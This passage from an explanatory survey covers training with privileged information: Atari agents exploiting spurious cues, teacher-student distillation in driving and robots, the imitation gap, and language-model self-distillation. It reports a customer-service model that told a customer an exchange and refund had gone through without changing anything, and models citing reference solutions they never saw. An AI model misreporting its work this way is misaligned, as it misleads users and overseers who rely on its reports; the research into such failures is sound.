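Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the type of network. The image-based agents use a *convolutional* network, which combines information from neighbouring pixels first. The ball comes up to the agent's paddle, while the opponent stays on the far side of the screen, so such a network may connect the paddle with the ball more easily than with the opponent. An agent that receives a list of numbers can read the opponent's height as easily as the ball's. But the agent with the ordinary image also had a convolutional network, so the masking must have helped too, perhaps by making the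 ball stand out. The larger ball in Neuwirth and Riley's game may have helped in the same way.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The HackAtari tests were stricter because the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In those tests, agents that saw the objects' appearance scored 12 against the lazy opponent, still far better than the −15 scored by agents that saw the ordinary image.

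Masking can also create a new dependence. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, but the mask removes the riverbanks because they do not count as objects. Agents with masked images still scored about 8,000 points, apparently by learning the river's course. When the researchers straightened the river, the agent that saw only the objects fell from 7,939 to 2,904, while the agent that saw the full image fell from 7,849 to 6,689.

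### Learning the rules of the game

The Pong agent mistakenly treated the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle as interchangeable because they move together. The ball's position determines whether the agent must move, and the opponent's paddle has no effect on a ball already travelling toward the agent. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to extract a causal model of the game that an agent could later use to plan.

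The COMET program records about 8,000 steps of play and searches for simple formulas that link the objects on the screen to the game's memory. For instance, it might find that the ball's height equals a number in memory minus 14. It then looks for the rule that updates this number at each step, such as adding the ball's vertical speed. Finally, a language model labels the stored numbers in plain words.

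COMET correctly found the numbers that store the ball's speed, but it inferred that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves towards the ball's position. The wrong rule was simpler and fit the vast majority of the recorded steps, so much the same regularity misled both COMET and the agents.

Dillies and colleagues propose two remedies. COMET could change the ball's speed in memory and check whether this directly changes the opponent's movement, or a language model could choose the more sensible rule. The first is stronger because it breaks the correlation, but it requires access to the game's internal state. The researchers made such changes by hand to check their models and had not yet built them into COMET. They also did not train an agent on the extracted models, so they have not yet shown that COMET can stop an agent from following the opponent's paddle.

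## Students trained by teachers that see more than they do

Delfosse and colleagues could delete the opponent's paddle from their Pong agent's input because the agent didn't need it. Other information is harder to remove. A robot learns to pick up a cup much faster if a simulator gives it the cup's exact position, but it won't be given that position in a real kitchen. A common compromise is to give the information to a teacher instead. The teacher learns the task in a simulator, where it can read the true position of everything, and a student with only cameras and body sensors learns to copy it. The student never receives the hint, so it cannot learn to rely on it. But the teacher used the hint to choose its actions, and some of those actions make little sense without it.

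### Learning by cheating

The method gets its name from *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The teacher drove in the CARLA simulator using a map of the nearby lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, taken from the simulator's records. The teacher learned from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. The student had one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command, and it learned to predict the teacher's waypoints.

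Copying the teacher works better than copying the autopilot directly, even though the teacher itself learned by copying the autopilot. Chen and colleagues explain that driving from images combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act. The teacher only has to learn to act, and the student can then concentrate on learning to see.

A teacher is also more useful than a recording because it can respond to the student's mistakes. In a procedure called *DAgger*, the student drives and the teacher labels each situation with the action it would take. If the student drifts towards the pavement, the teacher shows it how to get back.

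The student was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark, although that benchmark did not count collisions or running red lights as failures. On a stricter benchmark, it beat the previous best result in dense traffic by 18 percentage points.

The same method has since worked well in robotics. In *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025), a humanoid robot walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another and turns around to start again. The teacher received the positions of the objects and tables, the forces on the robot's fingers and the current stage of the task. The student received only camera images and the robot's readings of its own body. After training entirely in simulation, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts on the real robot. A person with over 1,000 hours of practice at controlling the robot remotely succeeded every time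 but took 21.4 seconds per cycle, compared with the student's 20.2. Copying probably worked well because a camera can show most of the information the teacher had.

### Where to put the privileged information

Designers can give privileged information to the agent, to a teacher or to the critic. An agent that receives the information directly can learn to follow it, as the driving models did with their target points. When a teacher receives it instead, the student doesn't get it as input but still learns behaviour from the teacher that depends on it.

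The critic is the safest place for a hint because it only helps to judge actions and never chooses them. The policy receives only what the agent has seen and done, and designers discard the critic when training ends. A hint given to the critic can therefore speed up learning, but the finished policy can't follow the hint because it never receives it. Ebi and colleagues point out that the critic can even receive what a privileged expert would do at each step, which lets designers use the expert's knowledge without training the policy to imitate the expert.

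The critic still needs information about what the agent has experienced. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor with a ball at the right end. If it has already checked the left end, it will probably walk right and find the ball quickly. If it has just started, it may go either way. A critic that receives only the positions of the robot and the ball has to give both situations the same value. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that the original privileged critic had this bias. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) credits Baisero and Amato with the correction, which gives the critic the agent's history as well as the true state.

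Even a correct privileged critic does not prevent a policy from learning shortcuts in the agent's own input. If the coin is always at the right end of the level, the policy can still learn to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

### Copying an average

The trouble with a privileged teacher follows from a short calculation. Let *s* be the true state and *o* what the student observes, including anything it remembers. Several states can look the same to the student, and P(*s* | *o*) is the probability of each. The teacher takes action *a* with probability *T*(*a* | *s*), and the student with probability *q*(*a* | *o*). When the student learns by imitation, training usually minimizes the *cross-entropy*, a measure of how poorly the student predicts the teacher's actions:

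−Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s* | *o*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *T*(*a* | *s*) log *q*(*a* | *o*).

The student's probabilities cannot depend on *s*, so the sum over states affects only the teacher's part:

−Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *T̄*(*a* | *o*) log *q*(*a* | *o*), where *T̄*(*a* | *o*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s* | *o*) *T*(*a* | *s*).

This is smallest when *q* equals *T̄*, so the best possible copy is the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the student cannot see. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, and the result explains the imitation gap. More data or a bigger network cannot close the gap, because the average is already the best solution to the training problem.

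Many robots, including the humanoid in *VIRAL*, instead learn by minimizing the squared difference between their actions and the teacher's. The student then learns the numerical average of the teacher's actions, so if the teacher moves one unit left in half the cases and one unit right in the other half, the student stands still.

Memory can narrow the gap between student and teacher. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) shows that a student with memory should aim for the expert's action averaged over whatever the student's whole history leaves unknown. For example, a robot that remembers finding one end of a corridor empty has nothing left to average over.

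### The lighthouse

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game they call Lighthouse. The agent starts at cell 0 of a corridor numbered from −10 to 10, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The agent can see only one cell to either side, though it remembers everything. The teacher knows where the goal is and reaches it in 10 steps.

Until the student sees an end, the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The teacher would go left half the time and right the other half, so the student learns to move left or right with equal probability at every step. A random walk takes *k*² steps on average to get *k* cells from its start, so the student needs 81 steps on average to reach cell 9 or −9, where it can see an end. The goal is equally likely to be at that end, one step away, or at the other end, 19 steps away. This adds 10 steps on average, for a total of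 91.

A much better strategy is to walk in one direction and turn back if necessary. The agent sees an end after 9 steps and then needs either 1 or 19 more, for an average of 19 in total. The student has the memory and the movements this requires. But the teacher always sees where the goal is, so it never demonstrates choosing a direction and sticking to it without that information.

The calculation assumes that the teacher labels situations no matter whose actions led to them, roughly as in DAgger. Memory would have a different effect if the student learned only from the teacher's own runs, where an agent that has taken one step right always continues right. The student would then choose its first step at random, treat that step as evidence of where the goal is, and walk to that end. Half the time the goal would not be there. The teacher never reaches an end without the goal, so the training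 would not determine whether the student turned back.

In experiments with a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see. Students did almost as well as possible when their teacher saw only as far as they did, but much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. But the largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students.

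The student's random walk is mainly a failure of capability, since the student goes straight to the goal once it knows where the goal is. This failure is also easier to detect than reliance on an arrow, because the student already acts without the hint during training and its low score is visible before deployment.

### Behaviour that the teacher never needs

When a teacher sees more than its student, the behaviour the student is most likely not to learn is looking for information. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), an agent must choose between two doors, one with gold behind it (a reward of 10) and one with a tiger (−100). It can listen for the tiger first, for a reward of −1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. A student that copies the expert picks a door at random and averages −45, ignoring discounting, whereas an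 agent that listens first gets 9 if its hearing is perfect.

*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025), by much of the *VIRAL* team, describes a similar problem with a real humanoid robot trained to open doors using only its camera and body sensors. The teacher received the position of its hands relative to the handle, so it did not need to look at the handle. Teachers succeeded 80–90% of the time in simulation, but their students levelled off at 50–70%.

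The researchers then trained the students further by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding them for getting through the door. Success rose to 81–86%, and the students began to do things the teacher had never shown them, such as keeping the handle in view. This is good evidence that copying the teacher had left out useful behaviour, although the extra practice may also have helped in other ways.

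### An expert driver with a student's view

Another remedy is to change what the teacher shows. The expert driver that taught TransFuser was a hand-written program that read the exact position and speed of every nearby road user. It could brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or pull out in front of a car with little room to spare because it had the car's exact speed. A student that copied it would see the expert brake for no apparent reason, or learn to accept gaps that it could not judge safely.

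Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert to act on roughly what the student could see. The new version, LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view and accounts for darkness and weather when deciding what is visible. It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards instead of relying on exact predictions, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when turning across traffic. Speed limit signs are often out of view, so it matches the typical speed of nearby vehicles when that is below the posted limit.

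The researchers then trained the same student model on the same amount of data from each expert. The table shows the driving scores. The students' scores are averages over three training runs.

| Expert | Student, Longest6 v2 | Student, Bench2Drive | Expert itself, Longest6 v2 | Expert itself, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 83.6 | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 | 73 | 96.8 |

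On the long routes, the student's score rose by half while the expert's stayed the same. LEAD completed less of each route than the original expert (93% compared with 100%), so it presumably matched that expert's score by committing fewer infractions. The student improved before the changes that reduced its bias towards target points.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from hiding information. LEAD also drives more cautiously, and a cautious style may be easier for an imperfect student to copy safely even if the student can see everything. Testing each change separately would help settle this. The method also takes a lot of work, because someone has to list what the student can see and rewrite the expert's rules to match. Nguyen and colleagues say they do not know whether it would work with learned experts or human drivers.

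### Mixing imitation with reward

If the teacher is fixed, the student can learn partly from reward. Designers often start with imitation and shift gradually towards reinforcement learning. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid that trained for 28,000 rounds, the last 20,000 with a weight of 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on imitation.

This works when the copied behaviour is a reasonable starting point, as it was for the robot that opened doors. It can fail when imitation leads the student away from the best strategy. In Weihs and colleagues' game Poisoned Doors, an agent chooses one of four doors. The first is always worth 1 but opens only with a fixed ten-digit code. Of the other three, one is worth 2 and two are worth −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the best door, so a student that copies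 it perfectly picks one of the last three doors at random and averages −0.67. Reinforcement learning would then have to undo this habit and find the right code by chance among 59,049 possibilities.

Their method, ADVISOR, adjusts how much the student imitates the teacher in each situation. It trains an extra policy by imitation alone and measures how far that policy's action probabilities are from the teacher's. If the distance is *d*, imitation gets the weight *w* = *e*<sup>−α*d*</sup>, where designers choose α, and reward gets 1 − *w*.

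In the lighthouse corridor, the extra policy gives each direction a probability of one half, while the teacher is certain. The distance *d* between them, a *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is then log 2, or about 0.69. With α at 4, imitation gets a weight of only 0.06, so the student learns almost entirely from reward. Once an end is in view, the extra policy agrees with the teacher, so *d* is zero and the student only copies the teacher.

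In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned an average of 1, the highest possible for an agent that doesn't know where the prizes are. The best of the other methods that combined imitation and reward earned −0.17, and training on reward alone earned 0. ADVISOR presumably learned to choose the locked door through reward and learned the code by imitating the teacher.

ADVISOR also helped in more realistic tasks. An agent that had to reach given coordinates in a simulated building succeeded 88% of the time with ADVISOR and 79% with reward alone. When the task was to find an object, the agent learned faster with ADVISOR but succeeded slightly less often in the end, 29.9% of the time against 31.6% with reward alone. The method needs a reward signal, and it leaves the student to explore alone where the teacher cannot help. If exploring there very rarely leads to success, the student may never learn the task.

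Vuorio and colleagues propose a method for cases with no reward signal. It infers the expert's goal, adds the designers' estimate of the penalty for exploring, and uses a simulator to plan under the remaining uncertainty. The expert never listens for the tiger, so its behaviour cannot reveal the penalty for listening. If designers set that penalty much too high, the agent will not listen either.

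### Teachers that keep to what the student can know

Designers can also train or instruct the teacher to give advice that the student can follow. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, tried this with language models in a text game about household chores. The teacher knew where every object was and corrected the student's failed attempts. They instructed it to use this knowledge without revealing it. For example, if the student needed a mug, the teacher could suggest checking where people usually keep mugs.

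They prove that the student's average performance per step is at least

*J* − *H*(ε + δ),

where *J* is the teacher's performance, *H* reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake, ε is the average difference between the teacher's actions and those of the best policy available to the student, and δ is an error that shrinks as training continues. More privileged information raises *J* but can also raise ε. In the experiments, students succeeded 73% of the time when the teacher used very little of its extra knowledge, 91% when it used a moderate amount, and only 5% when it used too much. Instructions to a language model are a loose constraint, though, and finding the right balance takes trial and error.

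*Racing the Clock* (2026) varies the teacher's knowledge more directly. It compares a planner that knows where an object is with one that has to search for it room by room. The second planner's demonstrations therefore include searching.

Another method, SITT, penalizes the teacher during training for actions that the student can't predict. The penalty competes with the task reward, so the teacher can perform worse, and designers must tune the balance between the two for each task.

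*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) avoids the penalty by restricting what information reaches the teacher's policy. One network converts the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the student's. Training makes the two lists match when they come from the same moment and differ when they come from different ones. Information that only the teacher has cannot help the lists match, so it tends to disappear from the teacher's list. The teacher's policy then learns from reward using only that list, and at deployment the same policy runs on the student's list. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach.

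One test, Corners, is similar to a two-dimensional lighthouse. The agent starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 steps to find the right corner, which only the teacher knows. The teacher needs 4 steps, and an agent that tours the corners needs at most 28. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and must turn to find obstacles that the teacher sees without turning. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional game about collecting objects. The table shows how often the students succeeded, averaged over five training runs. COSIL is a method that rewards the student both for doing the task and for staying close to the teacher.

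| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's runs | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| COSIL | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward only, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's information, the other methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, which confirms that the missing information caused the failures. The comparison is a little unfair to COSIL because the researchers tuned SITT for each task but used one fixed setting for COSIL.

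They also trained a probe to find the target corner from the teacher's list of numbers. It was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among four corners, while another probe recovered the agent's own position perfectly. Keeping the target corner out of the list depends on preventing the task reward from changing the networks that produce the lists. When the researchers let the reward change them, those networks apparently passed the target corner on to the teacher's policy. The teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28%.

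RAIL needs paired observations from the same moments, which a simulator can supply but separate recordings can't, and it isn't guaranteed to remove all private information. A teacher without that information also has to learn to search by trial and error, so it loses some of the advantage of being privileged. In the two simple grids, training the student directly on reward worked just as well as RAIL. RAIL did better in CollectHealth and in a simulated running task, where learning from the student's observations was harder.

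### Training without a teacher

Direct training on reward has become more practical for robots with cameras. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) use a vision network already trained on a large collection of images and leave it unchanged, which greatly reduces the computing needed for training. The policy receives only the inputs the real robot will have, while a critic receives the simulator's true state. The researchers compared this method, DRIFT, with training a student to copy a privileged teacher, using the same vision network and amount of computing for both.

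| Task | DRIFT, simulation | Copying, simulation | DRIFT, real robot | Copying, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | 99.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 99.3% | 93.6% | 76.7% | 30.0% |
| Inserting a peg | 82.3% | 78.5% | 66.7% | 23.3% |

The two methods performed similarly in simulation, so the imitation gap alone does not explain the large differences on the real robot. In further simulated tests, the copying student also did worse with heavier objects, shifted cameras and unfamiliar starting positions. Marangola and colleagues suggest that learning from reward produces more robust behaviour in general. The real-world figures are fairly rough because they come from the best of three training runs for each method, with 20 or 30 attempts per task.

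All three tasks use a single arm at a table. The humanoid tasks involve walking, balancing and grasping in sequence. Even the privileged teacher in *VIRAL* succeeded less than 10% of the time until the researchers started some of its practice from states that people had demonstrated. A student learning such a task from camera images and reward alone would also struggle to find its first successes, and it would have less information than the teacher.

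## Language models trained with the answer in view

Designers can give a language model privileged information just by adding it to the prompt. One model can therefore act as both teacher and student, without the need for a separate teacher. Students trained this way improved a great deal in some experiments, but in others they got worse and began to cite solutions that nobody had shown them.

### One model in two roles

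A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the same model serves as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and writes a solution. The teacher's prompt also includes a reference answer or worked solution. At each token of the student's solution, the teacher computes the probabilities it would have used, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those.

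The method is attractive because it provides more feedback. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually gives one reward for a whole solution, which does not show which step went wrong. The teacher's probabilities provide a signal at every token.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, using reference solutions written by a much larger model. The smaller model's accuracy on validation problems peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, it increasingly cited a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one problem, the model assumed that there were nine prices because the reference solution supposedly used nine values. It then doubted its own calculation because that solution supposedly gave a different answer.

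The researchers also tracked the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The gap shrank steadily with a larger teacher that saw only the question, but with the privileged teacher it dropped briefly and then stayed close to its initial level.

### A loss with a floor

Yang and colleagues explain this plateau with a short piece of algebra. Let *T<sub>r</sub>* be the teacher's distribution over the next token when it sees reference *r*, and let *S* be the student's distribution. Let *T̄* be the teacher's distribution averaged over all the references that could accompany the question. If KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then the average training loss is

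Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) KL(*T<sub>r</sub>* ‖ *S*) = KL(*T̄* ‖ *S*) + Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r*) KL(*T<sub>r</sub>* ‖ *T̄*).

The proof splits log(*T<sub>r</sub>*/*S*) into log(*T<sub>r</sub>*/*T̄*) + log(*T̄*/*S*). The second part does not depend on *r*, so averaging over references replaces *T<sub>r</sub>* with *T̄*.

The student can reduce KL(*T̄* ‖ *S*) to zero by matching the average teacher. The other term is the imitation gap, measured in units of information. It is the *mutual information* between the next token and the hidden reference, or how much knowing the reference helps to predict the teacher's next token. For a fixed teacher, training the student cannot reduce this term, because it does not depend on *S*.

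Suppose a problem has two equally likely solution routes, algebra and geometry, and the next token commits the solution to one of them. The teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever route its reference uses and 0.1 to the other. The average teacher is then split 50/50, and so is the best student. Its remaining loss is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 *nats*,

the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A student that gave algebra a probability of 0.8 would have a loss of 0.59, of which only 0.22 could be removed.

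### Memorising or imitating?

A floor on the loss explains why the gap stops shrinking, but not why accuracy falls. To explain the fall, Yang and colleagues look at individual updates. In the example, an algebra reference pushes the 50/50 student towards 0.9 for algebra, and a geometry reference pushes it equally hard the other way. These pushes cancel on average, but training uses only a few examples at a time, and the researchers argue that the effects can accumulate in the network. Early in training, the useful push towards the average teacher is larger than these, so the student improves. Once the student is close to that average, mostly the pushes from particular references remain, and the student begins to learn associations between questions and their hidden answers.

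This is easiest to see when every question has only one reference and comes up repeatedly. A student could memorise which route goes with each question, give that route a probability of 0.9, and reduce its training loss to zero. If it were equally confident on new questions but picked the right route only half the time, its average loss on them would be 0.88 nats, compared with 0.37 for a student that gave each route a probability of 0.5.

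However, this may not be what happened in the experiment. The main runs used 256 problems per step from a collection of about 123,000. If the diagnostic runs used the same settings, 100 steps covered about 25,600 problems, and the student would have seen almost none of them twice. It could still have learned misleading associations that many problems share, but memorising individual answers would have helped it little.

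A simpler explanation for the citations is that a teacher with a reference solution in its prompt may be more likely to use phrases such as "according to the reference solution", whatever the solution contains. Such phrases are then part of the average teacher's behaviour, so even a perfect student would copy them. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about the phrase "according to the hint". The citations therefore show that the student has picked up the teacher's phrasing, but they are weak evidence that it has memorised answers.

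Copied habits could also lower accuracy. A teacher that knows the answer has less need to check its work, much as the robot teachers in the door-opening experiment did not need to look at the handle. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this kind of training discouraged models from productively reconsidering their reasoning.

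Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the leakage by training on less of the teacher's distribution. The leakage was worst when they used only the teacher's most probable token and mildest when they used only the student's, but even then the citations increased.

### Letting the reward choose the direction

Their fix, RLSD, builds on *GRPO*, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several solutions to each question. A solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes all the tokens in a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

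RLSD keeps that direction and uses the teacher only to decide how much credit or blame each token gets. In a correct solution, a token's weight is the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. In an incorrect one, RLSD inverts the ratio, so tokens the teacher also favoured get less blame. The program limits the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, then mixes them with GRPO's equal weights.

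For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the ratio is 1.8, which the limit reduces to 1.2. With an equal mix, the token gets 1.1 times its usual credit. In a wrong solution, it would get 0.9 times the usual blame.

On five benchmarks of reasoning about images, the untrained model averaged 51.5%. Self-distillation raised this to 52.5%, GRPO to 53.9% and RLSD to 56.2%. Adding the self-distillation loss to GRPO gave 52.9%, which was worse than GRPO alone. RLSD's lead is surprisingly large, because the adjustment could change a token's credit by at most 10% and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The comparison does not isolate the change in method, because RLSD's teacher saw only the final answer while the self-distillation teacher saw a full solution.

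Yang and colleagues call RLSD structurally immune to leakage, which is a little too strong. The reference cannot turn credit into blame for any token, but it can still change the combined update by changing the tokens' relative weights. For example, a citation that the student happened to write in a correct solution could get slightly more credit. Still, RLSD leaves far less room for leakage than copying the teacher's probabilities does.

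In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) still train the student to copy the teacher, but give the teacher less weight where the two disagree strongly. The training target is proportional to *T*<sup>1−α</sup>*S*<sup>α</sup>, where α grows with the disagreement. In the two-route example, with α at 0.5, the target for the teacher's preferred route falls from 0.9 to 0.75. On a science benchmark outside the training data, the method maintained its performance, while ordinary self-distillation gradually declined. But a teacher may disagree with its student because the student is wrong, and the size of the disagreement alone cannot show when this is true.

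### Where privileged training helped

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, had better results with models that used software tools to plan trips and serve an online shop's customers. The hints came from a much larger model's successful tool calls, without its reasoning. Some hints gave the calls in full, some gave only the names of the tools, and others were summaries that the student model had written.

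In their method, π-Distill, the teacher attempts the task with the hint in view, and the student learns from those attempts. The designers can also train the teacher, which then maximizes

average reward − β KL(teacher ‖ student),

where a larger β holds the teacher closer to what the student would do without the hint. Because both roles share one network, training the teacher alone can also improve the student.

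The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model performed on new tasks without hints. The π-Distill results are the best of three variants on each task.

| Training | Customer service | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| Reward only | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| Self-distillation plus reward | 27.3% | 37.5% |
| π-Distill | 31.1% | 44.1% |

Penaloza and colleagues also counted words such as "hint" and "secret" in the model's output. These words became more common in the training attempts, where the teacher could see a hint, but showed no meaningful rise over 300 updates when the student was tested without hints. A word count would miss a student that had memorized a hint without mentioning it, so the student's higher scores on new tasks are better evidence that it had learned something useful. The final runs also penalized these words, but this reduced the leakage in training only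 modestly.

Some researchers use hints more sparingly. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails, because all the rewards are then equal. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of failing eight attempts in a row. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that adds a hint only after every attempt has failed, then lets the model try again. The model writes the hint itself, using the known answer to produce a general idea that would help with the problem. It gets no hints on easier problems, so it has to keep solving those alone. But Penaloza and colleagues point out that methods like this train the model with hints and rely on the improvement carrying over to when it has none.

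### Cues that the student could find

Another approach is to give the teacher only information that the student could recover. *ViCuR* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. For a circle with two crossing chords, its visual cue gives the segment lengths shown in the diagram, *x* and 8 on one chord and 4 and 6 on the other. An ordinary hint would instead name the theorem and state which lengths to multiply. The student sees the same diagram, so ideally the cue adds no information that the student lacks, and the mutual information in the loss is zero. In practice, a cue may also reflect its writer's choices.

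Tian and colleagues also added a small module that helps the student gather the relevant details from the image. On a geometry benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 52.4% with ordinary hints, 56.8% with visual cues, and 57.1% with both visual cues and the module, so the cues accounted for nearly all the gain.

Even with this improvement, self-distillation did worse than training on reward alone. Across seven broader benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 60.8%. Self-distillation lowered this to 58.2% with ordinary hints and 59.4% with cues and the module, while reward alone raised it to 65.4%. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter student finished slightly above its starting point with cues, but did better still with reward alone.

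The researchers marked the teacher's extra information with the word "Hint" and counted how many of the student's training attempts contained that word. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, had about 7,040 attempts. The table gives the counts for the larger student.

| Teacher | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, ordinary hints | 38 | 183 | 2,447 | 3,628 | 3,743 |
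| Same model, visual cues | 28 | 39 | 103 | 1,125 | 2,424 |
| Larger model, visual cues | 25 | 40 | 38 | 32 | 44 |
| Larger model, no hints | 26 | 22 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Visual cues delayed the leakage but did not prevent it. By the last epoch, about a third of the attempts with cues contained the word, compared with just over half of those with ordinary hints. This supports the simpler explanation of the citations, because the student learned to mention hints even when their content was visible in the image. The student picked up almost none of this habit from the larger teacher, perhaps because that teacher was less likely to mention its hints.

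### Why the studies disagree

One obvious difference is that Penaloza and colleagues kept the reward in every version of their training, while Yang and colleagues' self-distillation used only the teacher's probabilities. But the reward cannot be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues got large improvements without it. They trained three models on household tasks in a text game, programming tasks and customer service. In the household game, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 10% to 88% on new tasks when its teacher saw full records of successful attempts.

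What the student still had to learn probably matters more. The model that started at 10% could barely play the household game, and the records showed how. When the researchers paired each task with a record from a different household task, the trained model still reached 35%, so some of what it learned applied to household tasks in general. Records from an unrelated domain lowered its score to 5%.

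A model that is already capable can improve less from this training and can lose more ability. One of the three, trained to reason at length before acting, solved 63% of the customer service tasks before self-distillation, and it solved 89% of them in at least one of four attempts. After training with records of actions and the environment's responses, it solved only 47%. Yang and colleagues' student was also capable beforehand, since it could already reason about images.

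The choice of checkpoint, a saved version of the model, also makes the results look more different than they are. Penaloza and colleagues and Zou and colleagues each report the best average over three consecutive checkpoints, which leaves out any later decline, whereas Yang and colleagues show the decline. When Zou and colleagues combined self-distillation with GRPO in the household game, performance levelled off or fell after one pass through the training tasks, while performance with GRPO alone kept improving.

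The best balance in those combined runs gave the teacher's signal a weight of only 1%. The two signals have different scales, so this weight does not measure the teacher's share of the learning. With full records as hints, the model scored 95% in the household game, compared with 85% for GRPO alone, and it also did better on the other two sets of tasks. These results suggest that a teacher that has seen the answer is more useful as an addition to the reward than as a replacement for it.

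### Copying from the list

In October 2026, Zou and colleagues tested whether the hint that helps a model most when it can read it is also the best one for training. The table gives results for the reasoning model in the household game, where it solved 47% of new tasks before training. The middle column shows how much each hint raised the untrained model's success when included in the prompt, and the last column shows the trained model's success on new tasks without a hint.

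| Hint | Gain with hint in prompt | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | +30 points | 79% |
| Actions and reasoning | +10 points | 90% |
| Actions and responses | +8 points | 92% |
| Actions, responses and reasoning | +3 points | 91% |
| Written summary | +27 points | 80% |
| Written advice on strategy | +26 points | 88% |

The list of actions helped most when given in the prompt and least when used in training. With such a list, 71% to 89% of the models' actions appeared in it word for word. Some overlap would occur without copying, since any competent player has to pick up the pepper shaker before putting it on the counter. Even so, high success with a list in the prompt mostly shows that the model can follow the list.

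Longer hints were harder to copy. In more than half of all attempts, the models began with the last action in the record, as though they had already done the earlier ones. One tried to put down a pepper shaker that it had not yet picked up. The game returned a message that nothing had happened, and the model went on to complete the task.

In customer service, the reasoning model sometimes copied the result without doing the work. Its hint included the reference agent's reasoning, with order numbers and prices. In a third of its attempts, it called no tools, and most of those attempts quoted an order number or price from the hint. It told one customer that an exchange had gone through and stated the exact refund amount, although it had changed nothing in the shop's database.

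To separate copying from learning, Zou and colleagues changed the household game so that completing a task revealed a secret key, and scored the model only on whether it submitted the right key. When the hint contained just the key, the untrained model scored 98%, but it learned nothing from training with that hint. When the hint contained a full record of the task, replacing the correct key with a false one lowered success with the hint in view by 25 points but made almost no difference to what the model learned. Replacing the record with one from another task of the same type, while keeping the correct key, nearly halved performance after training, to 45%.

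Success with a hint predicted the results of training well on the programming tasks, but a more reliable measure is whether the hint makes the student's mistakes less probable. Zou and colleagues had another model mark the mistakes in failed attempts. They then compared how much the hint lowered the probability of the student's tokens at those mistakes with how much it lowered the probability of tokens at the same points in other attempts. This measure correlated positively with performance after training in all nine combinations of model and task, though only weakly in some. The overall size of the disagreement between teacher and student predicted performance in eight of the nine, but it also favoured hints made from the student's own failed attempts. So a rule that gives the teacher less weight wherever it disagrees with the student, as in *DemoPSD*, could discard useful corrections along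 with leaked answers.

### Planting a hint

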